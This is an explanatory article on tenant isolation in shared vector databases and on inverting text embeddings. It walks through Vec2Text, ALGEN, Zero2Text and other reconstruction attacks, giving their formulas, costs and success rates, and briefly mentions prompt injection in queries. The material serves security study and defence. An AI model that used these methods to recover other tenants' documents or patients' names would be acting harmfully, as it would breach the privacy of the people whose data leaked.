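# Embedding inversion and tenant isolation in shared vector databases

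## What does a shared vector database store, and who can reach it?

An embedding, also called a vector, is a fixed-length list of numbers that lets software compare texts by meaning. A vector database stores embeddings and returns the ones closest to a query. Embedding inversion means reconstructing a text, or facts about it, from its embedding. Tenant isolation means keeping customers' data separate on a shared system. When many customers share a vector database, a fault in tenant isolation can expose one customer's documents to another. Even if only the embeddings leak, they can reveal part of the original text.

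A tenant is a customer, department or user whose data must stay separate from everyone else's on the same system. *RedMem-Store* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the social network RedNote keeps short "memories" about 400 million users so that a language model can personalise its answers. When the researchers gave each user a separate collection in Qdrant, a widely used vector database, one machine ran out of room for new collections at roughly 10,000 users. Cost and limits like this one push operators towards a shared index, one search structure that holds the vectors of many tenants.

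### From document to record

Many vector databases serve retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from passages found by a search. *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, a short guide from Bavaria's data protection commissioner (BayLfD), describes the usual sequence. Software first cuts the source documents into passages and turns each passage into a vector. When a user asks a question, the software searches those vectors and adds what it finds to the question before the language model sees it.

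Suppose tenant A, a law firm, wants to store a thirty-page contract. The firm's application first splits the contract into chunks, passages that it will embed as single units. In the commercial database Pinecone, this happens before upload, and each chunk becomes a separate record. Chunk sizes vary widely. Some applications store single sentences, while a connector from Airbyte, a company whose software copies data between systems, allows up to 8,191 tokens (words or pieces of words) per chunk, which is many pages of text.

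Each chunk then goes through an encoder, a model trained to give similar inputs nearby lists of numbers, called vectors. The encoder fixes the length of the list, so a sentence and a full page produce vectors of the same length. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) uses three encoders, which produce vectors of 768, 1,024 and 1,536 numbers. Vectors from different encoders are not comparable, so the application must use the same encoder for documents and queries.

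A vector database stores records, each with an identifier, a vector and, usually, metadata. The sample record in Pinecone's *Data modeling* has the identifier "document1#chunk1", and its metadata include the document's title, web address and date, plus a field called "chunk_text" that contains the passage itself. For databases with several tenants, Pinecone suggests starting each identifier with the tenant's name, so the identifier alone can reveal whose document it is. Each Pinecone record can hold 40 KB of metadata, enough for several thousand words of English. Qdrant's records have the same parts, but it calls a record a "point" and its optional metadata a "payload". Each RedNote memory also consists of raw text, a vector and metadata.

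Storing the text beside the vector is the simplest way to supply the words a language model needs, since the model cannot answer from a list of 1,536 numbers. An application can instead store only a pointer and fetch the passage from another system, but this adds a step to every search.

### From query to result

A lawyer at the firm now asks about notice periods. The application embeds the question and sends the database the query vector and a limit on the number of results. It also sends a metadata filter if the developer included one. This filter is a condition on stored fields, such as the tenant's identifier. The sample response in Qdrant's *Similarity Search* contains only three identifiers and their scores. Qdrant adds the stored text or vectors only if the application requests them. A RAG application requests the text, or looks it up by identifier, and pastes it into the model's prompt.

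The score is most often the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The denominator divides out the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Qdrant scales every incoming vector to length 1, so the dot product alone then gives the cosine.

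Two dimensions are enough to show what can go wrong. The lawyer's question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Tenant A's own contract has (0.6, 0.8), and a contract belonging to tenant B, a rival firm, has (0.8, 0.6). All three vectors have length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The similarities are:

- with A's contract, 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- with B's contract, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.00

If the search has no filter and a limit of one, A's lawyer gets B's contract, even though nobody attacked the system and the search worked correctly. With a filter on the tenant's identifier, the lawyer gets A's own contract, which is a good match at 0.96. Arceo and Narsing (2026) explain in *Securing the Agent* that search ranks documents by relevance, which does not determine whether a user may see them. They therefore require every result to be relevant enough to the query and the access policy to permit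 this user to see it. The database does not enforce the second condition by itself. According to Pinecone's *Indexes*, a query without a metadata filter searches the entire namespace, Pinecone's term for a partition of an index.

Real collections hold millions of vectors, and the time needed to compare a query with every vector grows in proportion to their number. Most vector databases therefore offer an approximate search method. *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) introduced a common one, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). HNSW links each vector to a limited number of nearby vectors and arranges these links in layers. The bottom layer contains every vector. HNSW picks each vector's highest layer at random, with steeply lower odds for higher layers, so the top layer has only a few vectors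 and long links between them.

A search starts at a fixed vector in the top layer. It computes the query's distance to that vector's neighbours, moves to the closest, and repeats this until no neighbour is closer than the current position. Then it drops to the next layer, where the links are shorter, and continues from the same vector. In the bottom layer, the search keeps a list of the best candidates and returns the closest of them. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. The search sometimes misses a true nearest neighbour, and a longer candidate list makes this rarer but slows the search.

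The basic algorithm links vectors by distance, regardless of who owns them. In a shared index, tenant A's contract may well be linked to tenant B's, and a search on A's behalf may compute distances to B's vectors even when a filter later keeps them out of the results.

### Four positions an attacker may hold

A tenant who can only query has a legitimate account and sees what the application returns, which is an answer, perhaps with the quoted passages, and sometimes identifiers and scores. An attacker in this position tries to get another tenant's records into the results. Arceo and Narsing count this attacker among the adversaries their design must stop, including one who writes instructions into a query to manipulate the language model. A successful attack usually returns readable text, so the attacker doesn't need to invert embeddings unless the interface returns vectors and withholds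 the text.

An attacker may obtain vectors without the text, from a cache, from traffic between two services, or from a database that never held the text. Elaasar and Lopes assume such an attacker, who knows which encoder produced the vectors and can run it on texts of their choice but has no access to its internal workings. The attacker sees rows of numbers, perhaps with some metadata. Many operators have treated such rows as harmless, assuming that an embedding keeps the meaning of a text and discards the wording.

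According to documentation that a user quotes in the forum thread *Data Retention in the Business Plan*, the code editor Cursor uploads a customer's code in small chunks, computes embeddings, discards the code when the request ends, and keeps the embeddings with hashes and file names. In security notes quoted by Willison (2025), Cursor considered inversion "somewhat difficult" in its setting because the attacks then known needed access to the encoder and worked on short strings. It conceded, however, that an intruder in the vector database could definitely learn things about the customers' code.

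Someone with a stolen drive or a copied backup has the files that the database wrote to disk. Tian and colleagues describe how Qdrant divides a collection into segments, each with its own vector store, metadata store and search index. According to Qdrant's *Points*, Qdrant also writes every change to a log before applying it. A metadata filter offers no protection here, because the running software applies it to queries and this attacker sends none. Unless the files are encrypted and the key is elsewhere, the attacker has every tenant's vectors, and every tenant's text too if the records include it.

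*Someone with the operator's administrative rights* may be an employee, or an outsider with an employee's credentials. Disk encryption does not stop such a person, because the running system decrypts the data to search it. Qdrant's "scroll" command pages through all stored records without needing any record's identifier, and returns their text and vectors on request. An administrator can also watch data arrive. Some operators run the encoder for their customers. With Pinecone's integrated embedding, customers send plain text both when they store a document and when they search, so the operator receives the text even if the customer keeps none in the metadata. Arceo and Narsing exclude an insider with access to the infrastructure from their threat model, and their filters do not defend against one.

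Inversion matters most when vectors leak without their text, because a thief who has a record's "chunk_text" field can read it directly. Published reconstruction rates measure the risk that remains after an operator has removed the text or stored it somewhere safer. They can badly understate what a breach of an ordinary RAG database would expose.

### Measuring a reconstruction

Studies of inversion mostly use four measures to compare the rebuilt text with the original. They report the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

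| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Exact match | The share of texts rebuilt word for word, under a matching rule that the study states. Elaasar and Lopes ignore capitals and strip white space. |
| BLEU | The share of the reconstruction's word runs, usually of one to four words, that also occur in the original, with a penalty for output that is too short. |
| ROUGE-L | The longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed, relative to their lengths. |
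| BERTScore | The average similarity between each word piece in one text and its closest counterpart in the other, by the cosine of their embeddings. |

BLEU and ROUGE-L, which were developed to evaluate machine translations and summaries, count only matching words. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) proposed another measure because of the errors this causes. For example, when the original is "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

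An illustrative pair from Elaasar and Lopes shows how widely the measures can differ. The original is "The novel was first published in London in 1847 by Smith, Elder & Co." and the reconstruction moves "in London" to the end. The reconstruction keeps all the information but fails exact match. Its ROUGE-L score is about 0.85 because 11 of the 13 words (leaving out the ampersand) are still in order.

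High scores can also hide a serious error. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" with the same sentence at 20%. BERTScore was 0.97. ROUGE-L is 0.86 because six of the seven words match in order, which is slightly higher than for the novel, even though the one fact worth stealing is wrong. BLEU is lower for the revenue sentence than for the novel, roughly 0.49 against 0.80, but only because changing a word in the middle of a short sentence breaks most of its runs of consecutive words. None of the four measures directly tests whether an attacker has recovered a name, a diagnosis or an amount, so a study has to count those separately.

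Raw BERTScore values also need caution because they cluster near the top of the scale. With RoBERTa-large, the usual model for English, they often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. A Hugging Face forum user who asked *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?* had got 0.86 for two unrelated sentences. Zhang and colleagues propose taking the average score b of randomly paired sentences and converting each raw score R to (R − b) / (1 − b). In the example that comes with the software package, *bert-score 0.3.13*, this turns 0.959 into 0.759, which implies a b of about 0.83. With that b, a raw score of 0.87 becomes roughly 0.24.

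## How can text be rebuilt from an embedding?

A short text carries much less information than its embedding has room for. T5, a family of language models from Google, splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000. Picking one token out of 32,000 takes log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits, so 32 tokens, or roughly 25 words, carry at most about 480 bits. An embedding of 768 numbers with 32 bits each takes up 24,576 bits, about fifty times as much. Jack Morris, who helped develop the best-known inversion attack, starts from this mismatch in a magazine article, The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*

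Not all of those bits are usable, but a vector can still hold far more than the text needs. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) computes a vector's capacity as its number of effective dimensions times log₂ B, where B is the number of distinguishable values per dimension. With only four distinguishable values per dimension, 768 numbers could hold 1,536 bits, three times what the text needs.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, express the same comparison as a limit on the number of tokens L that one vector can hold:

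L ≤ (d × b) / log₂ |V|

Here d is the length of the vector, b is the number of bits per number and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For 768 numbers of 32 bits and a vocabulary of 32,000, the limit is about 1,640 tokens. To test how much a language model could read out of one vector in practice, the researchers put a single adjustable vector in front of a frozen model's input and tuned it until the model reproduced a chosen text. With Llama-3.1-8B this worked for book passages of up to 1,568 tokens, but only up to 792 tokens for random words. The maximum is higher for book passages because the model can predict part of ordinary prose by itself, so the vector has to supply only the rest.

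### Why room is not enough

Kuratov and colleagues tuned each vector to reproduce its text. An attacker instead has a vector that an encoder computed for search, and no later processing can restore information that the encoder discarded.

Many encoders finish by averaging one vector per token into a single vector. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, conclude that no exact inverse exists because many sets of token vectors share the same average. This matters less in practice because there are only finitely many 32-token texts, and two of them collide only if all 768 numbers in their embeddings match. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in decoder-only language models, which generate text from left to right, different prompts almost surely give different vectors at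 the last token. The theorem does not cover encoders that average, but Morris reports in The Gradient that the experiments described there never produced a collision either.

If every text has a distinct vector, only one text matches a given vector, but the attacker still has to find it among about 10¹⁴⁴ possible sequences of 32 tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues can rebuild a prompt exactly if they have the model's internal vectors for every position, because they can then identify the tokens one at a time. They don't give an efficient way to do this from the last position's vector alone.

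In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) measured how much text a trained decoder can recover from a single vector. He froze several small encoders and trained a new decoder for each, using about 24 hours on an H100 GPU, to output the original 512 tokens. The decoder got 77% of the tokens right with an encoder trained to regenerate its input, but only 5.5% with one trained for retrieval, hardly more than the 4.7% with an untrained encoder. Each vector had 1,024 numbers, enough to hold the text. The inputs were sixteen times as long as Morris's 32 tokens, so the result does not rule out recovering short texts. But it does suggest that extra capacity in a vector helps recovery little unless training makes the encoder use it.

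### What retrieval training keeps

Retrieval training does favour some kinds of information. GTR, an encoder from Google that appears in many inversion studies, is a good example. Ni, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers*, took the encoder half of T5 and averaged its output into 768 numbers. They trained it on about two billion question-and-answer pairs from the web, then on search data. For a question q and its matching passage p⁺, training increases the ratio

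exp(cos(q, p⁺) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(q, pⱼ) / τ)

in which q and p stand for the embeddings, the sum runs over all passages in a batch of 2,048 pairs, and τ is a constant, here 0.01. The ratio approaches 1 when the question lies clearly closer to its own passage than to all the others.

Because τ is so small, a lead of 0.1 in cosine multiplies a passage's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Passages on unrelated subjects soon have little effect on training, which comes to depend on the few that are nearly as close to the question as the right one. If the question is who founded a certain company, these are likely to be passages about other companies. The company's name distinguishes the right passage from the others, so an encoder that dropped names would do badly at this task.

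In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 25 versions of the language model BERT for retrieval and measured how easily a classifier could read a person's gender and occupation from the embedding of a biography. Their score is higher when the classifier needs fewer examples. Retrieval training raised the score by 9–47% for gender and 19–38% for occupation.

The training objective does not directly reward keeping exact wording, and wording seems to be lost first as texts get longer. *Rep2Text* (2025) found this pattern in vectors from a general language model, Llama-3.1-8B. As Wikipedia extracts grew from 8 to 64 tokens, the overlap in single words between reconstruction and original fell from about 0.60 to 0.36, while names and topics were better preserved.

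### First words, then sentences

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, tried to recover the words of a sentence without their order. Their black-box attack, which needs no access to the encoder's internals, runs public sentences through the encoder and trains a second model to predict each sentence's words from its vector. They scored the attack with F1, which combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of original words found. On sentences from novels, the best version reached an F1 of 74% against the ALBERT encoder. The score fell only to 72% when the attacker trained on Wikipedia instead of novels.

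They also inferred who wrote a sentence. With 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, a simple classifier working on embeddings was 1.5 to 3 times as good as earlier methods at picking authors out of a group of hundreds. Encoders trained to place neighbouring sentences close together leaked the most. The researchers attribute this to the fact that neighbouring sentences usually share an author, so the training also pulls each author's sentences together.

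The list of words recovered from an embedding can omit all the information an attacker wants. Li and colleagues reran the word-recovery attacks on five encoders and found that they recovered mostly words like "the" and "to", and less than 3% of the named entities (such as people, places and organisations). Even a perfect list would not distinguish "Alice likes Bob" from "Bob likes Alice", because it does not include word order.

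Their own attack, GEIA (generative embedding inversion attack), writes whole sentences. It uses GPT-2, a language model that predicts each word from the words before it, and puts the embedding in front of the first word as if it were a word itself. If the embedding has the wrong length, an extra layer converts it. Training minimises

L = −Σᵢ log Pr(wᵢ | f(x), w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where f(x) is the embedding of sentence x and wᵢ is its i-th word. In other words, the model learns to give each correct word a high probability, given the embedding and the words so far. To attack, it starts from the embedding alone and writes until it produces an end marker.

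GEIA recovered 28–56% of named entities from chat messages, depending on the encoder, but only 15–18% from Wikipedia-based text, where names are more varied. When reconstructing a question about the population of Fresno, it usually recovered the question but missed the city in seven out of ten attempts. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tragoudaras and Aslanidis, 2025) reproduced GEIA's findings on several encoders.

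GEIA reconstructs each sentence once and has no step for checking the result, so it would not detect an error such as writing "Denver" where the original had "Fresno".

### Vec2Text: guess, embed, correct

The attacker can check a guess, however, by running it through the same encoder and comparing the result with the stolen vector. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, built their attack, Vec2Text, around this check. They state the goal as

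x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

where e is the stolen embedding, φ is the encoder and x̂ is the text whose own embedding has the highest cosine similarity with e. A cosine of exactly 1 tells the attacker that the guess is right, provided that collisions are as rare as they seem. Since nobody can try all 10¹⁴⁴ texts, Vec2Text uses two trained models to steer the search.

The first model, the inverter, produces an initial guess. Like GEIA, it learns from pairs of texts and embeddings. A small network expands the embedding into 16 vectors of the size that T5 accepts, and T5 turns these into text. The guess typically has the right topic and some of the right words, often in the wrong order.

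The attacker then embeds this guess and passes the result to the second model, the corrector, which has four inputs:

- the target embedding e
- the embedding of the current guess
- the difference between the two, number by number
- the text of the current guess

The corrector expands each of the three vectors into 16, as the inverter does, and places the resulting 48 vectors before the tokens of the guess. A 32-token guess therefore makes a sequence of 80. The corrector writes a new text from this sequence.

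The researchers ran the inverter on texts they already had, embedded its wrong guesses, and trained the corrector to output the true text each time. This way, the corrector learns which changes in wording go with which differences between embeddings. It makes only one correction per text during training, but in an attack, the attacker embeds each correction and feeds it back as the next guess, for up to 50 rounds.

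An attacker who keeps only one guess per round can get stuck on text that is close but wrong, so the strongest version keeps several candidates. With b candidates, the corrector proposes b new versions of each, and the attacker embeds all b² and keeps the b whose embeddings are closest to the target. The researchers tried values of b up to 8, which means up to 64 encoder queries per round and 3,200 over 50 rounds. At the 2023 price they quote for OpenAI's encoder, $0.0001 per 1,000 tokens, 3,200 queries cost about one cent for a 32-token text.

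The sentences and similarities in this example are invented. A law firm has stored the embedding of "The lease with Orrin Dale ends on 3 May 2027."

| Stage | Text | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|
| First guess | The contract with Owen Dale expires in March 2027. | 0.88 |
| Round 1 | The lease with Orin Dale ends in May 2027. | 0.95 |
| Round 2 | The lease with Orrin Dale ends on 5 May 2027. | 0.99 |
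| Round 3 | The lease with Orrin Dale ends on 3 May 2027. | 1.00 |

The first guess has the gist, but the first name and the month are wrong. The attacker embeds the guess, finds that its cosine similarity to the target embedding is 0.88, and gives the corrector the text, both embeddings and their difference. The corrector changes "contract" to "lease" and March to May, and gets the first name nearly right. In round 2 it proposes "5 May" and "3 April". The attacker embeds both versions and keeps "5 May" because it scores higher. The corrector fixes the day in round 3, and the attacker stops because the cosine is 1.00.

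Morris and colleagues embedded a Wikipedia sentence about the German painter Nabo Gass, then tried to rebuild it from the embedding. The first guess had the right name but the wrong birth date and birthplace. The second guess's embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original's, yet the day and town were still wrong. The third guess lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact. An attacker who stops at 0.99 may therefore have a fluent sentence with a false date.

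### The original results

Morris and colleagues attacked two encoders, GTR-base and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. For GTR, they trained Vec2Text on five million Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens. For OpenAI's encoder, they used MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, and trained one version on texts of up to 32 tokens and another on texts of up to 128. Each model had about 235 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and the slowest to train took about two days on four GPUs.

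The table gives BLEU, on a scale of 0 to 100, followed by the percentage of exact matches. The test texts came from the same collections as the training texts. The test texts in the last column averaged 81 tokens.

| Stage | GTR, 32 tokens | OpenAI, up to 32 tokens | OpenAI, up to 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 31.9 / 0.0% | 26.2 / 0.0% | 17.0 / 0.6% |
| 1 correction | 50.7 / 0.0% | 44.1 / 5.2% | 29.9 / 1.4% |
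| 20 corrections | 83.9 / 40.2% | 61.9 / 15.0% | 43.1 / 3.2% |
| 50 corrections | 85.4 / 40.6% | 62.3 / 14.8% | 44.4 / 3.4% |
| 50 corrections, several candidates | 97.3 / 92.0% | 83.4 / 60.9% | 55.0 / 8.0% |

The 92% often quoted in later work is the best result in this table, obtained with short passages, one encoder, familiar material and the full search. With OpenAI's encoder and texts of similar length the rate was 61%, and with longer texts it was 8%. Corrections beyond the twentieth added almost nothing by themselves, but keeping several candidates more than doubled the exact matches in every column. A GPT-2 decoder of the GEIA type scored a BLEU of 1.0 on the same GTR task and got no passage exactly right.

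Most of the gain comes from re-embedding each guess. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained a corrector that saw the target and the guess but not the guess's embedding. After 50 rounds with a single candidate, it recovered 4.2% of texts exactly, compared with 52.0% for the full corrector. The quality of the first guess hardly matters. The full corrector reached 50.0% in 20 rounds when it started from random tokens, compared with 51.6% when it started from the inverter's guess.

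The attack also worked on unfamiliar material, though less well on longer texts. On BEIR, a set of search benchmarks that Vec2Text had not seen in training, it exactly rebuilt 66% of Quora questions, which averaged 16 tokens. On news articles of 128 tokens, its BLEU score was only 14.5, although about half the tokens were right. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reproduced the result for short texts and found the trained models sensitive to length.

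The test on hospital records is the most relevant to personal data. Morris and colleagues took clinical notes from MIMIC-III, a research database whose real names had been removed to protect patients and replaced with invented ones. They kept only notes with at least one name, cut them to 32 tokens and embedded them with GTR. Vec2Text rebuilt 26% of the notes exactly, but recovered 94% of first names, 95% of last names and 89% of full names. Its first guess alone recovered 11% of full names.

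The exact-match rate understates the leak, because the attack recovered only about a quarter of the notes exactly but revealed the patient's name in nearly all of them. Some names came back slightly garbled, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson". Medical detail was harder to recover, and common words such as "arrived" and "transferred" came back more reliably than specific terms such as "hypoxic". The short notes also favoured the attacker, because a name makes up a good part of a note of about 25 words. These figures do not carry over to a full-page chunk in which a name occurs once.

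### What the attacker needs

Vec2Text needs the stolen vectors, a large set of training texts with their embeddings, and the ability to query the encoder during the attack. It does not need the encoder's parameters, and the training texts do not have to come from the victim.

Anyone who can query the encoder can meet the second requirement by embedding public text to make the pairs. The researchers estimate that embedding five million documents of 70 tokens with OpenAI's encoder would have cost $35 in 2023. Training costs more. Elaasar and Lopes, who adapted Vec2Text to newer commercial encoders, spent about 61 hours on five GPUs training the inverter and corrector for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The corrector's training data included about 192 GB of stored guesses.

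An attacker who has trained a corrector for one encoder can use it on any vector from that encoder, including those of every tenant in a shared database where all tenants use the same commercial encoder. Attacking a different encoder requires training again. The attacker must also know which encoder produced the vectors and have unaltered copies of them, since added noise can disrupt a corrector trained on clean vectors.

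Newer attacks reduce these requirements. ALGEN needs only a small number of leaked vectors, and Zero2Text doesn't train an inversion model in advance. All the attacks compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) still need either access to the encoder or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings.

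## Can it be done without training pairs or knowledge of the encoder?

Embeddings can be inverted without training pairs or knowledge of the encoder, but less accurately. Vec2Text is trained on about five million texts paired with their embeddings, and in its most accurate setting it queries the encoder thousands of times for each text it reconstructs. Newer attacks drop one or more of these requirements, but none has matched the word-for-word recovery that Vec2Text achieves when all of them are met.

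### A thousand pairs instead of millions

*ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) splits the attack into two parts. The attacker first trains a text generator for an encoder of their own choice, which requires nothing from the victim, then works out how to convert the victim's vectors into that encoder's vectors. Chen and colleagues used the two halves of FLAN-T5, a variant of T5, as encoder and generator, and trained the generator on 150,000 public web texts in about three hours on one GPU.

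For the second part, the attacker needs b texts and the victim's embeddings of them. The attacker runs the same texts through their own encoder and gets two tables with b rows each: E_V, with the victim's embeddings, and E_A, with the attacker's. The aim is a matrix W that turns each row of E_V into the matching row of E_A as closely as possible. The least-squares solution, which has the smallest total squared error, is

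W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A

The attacker multiplies a stolen vector by W and gives the result to the generator. Fitting W takes one calculation, with no training.

For a two-dimensional example, suppose the victim's encoder gives two known texts the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attacker's encoder gives them (0, 1) and (−1, 0). W is then a 90-degree rotation. A stolen vector (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 of the first known vector plus 0.8 of the second, so W maps it to 0.6 × (0, 1) + 0.8 × (−1, 0) = (−0.8, 0.6).

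With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN reached a ROUGE-L of 38 to 46 out of 100, depending on the victim's encoder, and about 41 for two OpenAI encoders. The generator scored 54 on vectors from its own encoder, which means that much of the remaining error comes from the generator. A better generator might raise the results. Vec2Text scored below 20 when Chen and colleagues trained it on the same 1,000 pairs.

Thirty pairs were enough for a score above 20. A single pair gave about 10, which Chen and colleagues describe as a partially successful attack, but that score is weak evidence of a leak. Random vectors scored 7 on the same test, and the formula gives another reason for doubt. With fewer pairs than dimensions, the inverse in the formula does not exist, and the usual substitute, the pseudo-inverse, ignores every direction the known vectors do not cover. If the attacker in the example knows only the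 first pair, the stolen vector becomes (0, 0.6), a shortened copy of the one embedding the attacker already had. The generator therefore receives nearly the same input whatever the stolen text was about.

The results with 1,000 pairs also depend on test texts that resemble the training material, since the generator's training texts, the pairs and the test texts all came from one web collection. On passages from a search benchmark, ROUGE-L was 15–22. Names and numbers were hard to recover even within the web collection. Chen and colleagues measured an overall F1 of 20–24% for named entities in the reconstructions against those in the originals. For OpenAI's encoder, F1 was 34% for organisations and 14% for dates.

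*Embedding Inference Attack* describes ALGEN's leaked sample as vectors without their documents. That cannot be right, because the attacker needs the texts to compute E_A. An attacker can get pairs by embedding public text or, in a shared database, by being a tenant. If the whole database leaks, a tenant only has to find their own vectors and match them to the documents they already have. Even a small account can supply a thousand pairs this way, and they work against every other tenant on the same encoder.

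An earlier attack also worked from leaked pairs alone. In *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024), Huang, Tsai and colleagues trained a substitute for the victim's encoder on the pairs and attacked the substitute without querying the original. Chen and colleagues report that it needed about 8,000 pairs.

### No inverter trained in advance

An attacker who can query the encoder may not need to train anything specifically for that encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSInvert, which uses a general language model to propose text and favours proposals whose embeddings lie close to the stolen vector. The same procedure works for any encoder that the attacker can query.

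ZSInvert recovers what a text is about much more reliably than its wording. On web passages from MS MARCO, its reconstructions had a word-overlap F1 of roughly 50 to 60 out of 100. On Enron's publicly released internal emails, 82–92% of the reconstructions revealed at least something about the original.

*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) saves queries by doing most of the scoring on the attacker's own machine. The attack writes the text one token at a time. If the text so far is "The lease", a small language model proposes up to 1,000 next tokens, such as "with", "ends" and "agreement". The attacker embeds each extended sentence with a local encoder, which requires no queries, and uses a matrix W to estimate the embedding the victim's encoder would produce. The attacker then sends only the most promising sentences to the victim's encoder and uses their true embeddings to improve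 W.

The method for fitting W is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries. At each step, W minimises

Σᵢ ‖eᵢW − ẽᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

where eᵢ is the local embedding of a sentence that the attacker has already sent, ẽᵢ is the victim's embedding of it, and λ is a small constant, here 0.1. If E and Ẽ are the tables of all such embeddings so far, the solution is

W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹ EᵀẼ

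where I is the identity matrix. This resembles ALGEN's formula, with the conversion running the other way, from the attacker's space to the victim's. The added λI means that the inverse always exists, even after a handful of queries. After each batch of queries the attacker adds the new rows and solves again.

ALGEN fits one matrix W for all texts, while Zero2Text fits a new one for each stolen vector. Zero2Text uses sentences that resemble the text it is trying to rebuild, so W becomes most accurate for similar text. On medical abstracts, Kim and colleagues used W to convert the local embedding of the true text and compared the result with the stolen vector. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the cosine was 0.61 with Zero2Text's matrix and 0.32 with ALGEN's.

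W is unreliable in the early rounds, and the scoring allows for this. Each candidate's score is

Z(y) + c × Z(cos(eW, e_v))

Here y is the language model's score for the token, e_v is the stolen vector, and Z puts the two quantities on a common scale. The weight c is the average cosine similarity between the converted and true embeddings of the sentences just sent. When W predicts badly, c is low and y counts for more. The attack keeps the ten best sentences after each round and stops at 32 tokens.

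Zero2Text reached a ROUGE-L of about 25 to 26 against two OpenAI encoders, on both web passages and medical abstracts. ALGEN, with 1,000 pairs from a different collection, scored about 14 to 15. Zero2Text's reconstructions are typically paraphrases. It reconstructed a passage on BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation, as a sentence that named BACnet and its purpose but matched the original's wording only in short stretches.

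Kim and colleagues report that Vec2Text does far worse, at about 8 to 9, but they trained it on only 1,000 pairs. Vec2Text needs a few million queries for training, which cost tens of dollars at 2023 prices, and an attacker who can send thousands of queries per text can usually afford that. The comparison shows that Zero2Text is the better choice for someone who has no time or hardware for training, or who wants only a few texts, but not that it beats a fully trained Vec2Text.

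Zero2Text sent an average of 2,180 sentences to the encoder per text, compared with 3,144 for Vec2Text. Most of Zero2Text's sentences were unfinished and therefore short, so it sent about 13,900 tokens per text, compared with 82,600 for Vec2Text. At $0.0001 per 1,000 tokens, running Zero2Text on a million stolen vectors would cost roughly $1,400 in queries. Kim and colleagues use "unknown" to mean that the attacker cannot see the encoder's parameters. The attacker still has to know which service to query.

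### All tokens at once

An attacker can also lose access to the encoder before the attack begins, for example if the provider withdraws the model or limits queries. Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained an inverter that does not query the encoder after training.

Masked diffusion starts from a row of hidden tokens, here 32, and fills them in over several passes. During training, the model receives each text's embedding and the text with some tokens hidden, and learns to predict the missing ones. The embedding controls how strongly each layer of the network scales and shifts its internal values. In an attack, the model starts with every token hidden and predicts all 32 at once. It can then hide the 5% of tokens with the lowest confidence and predict them again, using the others as context. Eight passes are enough, and a later pass can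 correct an early mistake, which a model that writes strictly from left to right cannot do.

The attack still requires many training pairs. Xiao trained a separate model for each of three encoders, using two million texts per model. Xiao explains in a blog post about the work that the attacker needs to query the encoder to produce this training data.

The post also gives the result that drew attention, a token accuracy of 81.3% for the encoder Qwen3-Embedding. In the February 18 version of the paper, Xiao adds that this is accuracy on the training data and warns against reading it as performance on new texts. The figure also comes from decoding the tokens from left to right, so it does not measure the parallel procedure the paper argues for.

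Even if the 81.3% figure is right, few texts would be recovered in full. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all 32 tokens right would be 0.813³², or about one in 750. Real errors cluster, so some texts come out perfectly while others fail badly. The best exact-match rate in the paper is 13.1%, from a variant that writes a draft from left to right and then refines it. Vec2Text's best result at this length was 92%, though with a different encoder and different texts. Xiao attributes the gap to the model never checking whether its output would produce the stolen embedding.

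### An unknown encoder and no pairs

Suppose the attacker has only a stolen table of vectors. They don't know which encoder produced it, cannot query that encoder, and have none of the texts. They can exploit only the vectors' positions relative to each other.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec for this situation, a method that translates the stolen vectors into the space of an encoder the attacker does have. It is based on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture that large neural networks converge on the same representation of the world. For text, Jha and colleagues make the stronger conjecture that encoders trained with the same kind of objective share an underlying geometry, and that one can learn to translate between them without matched pairs.

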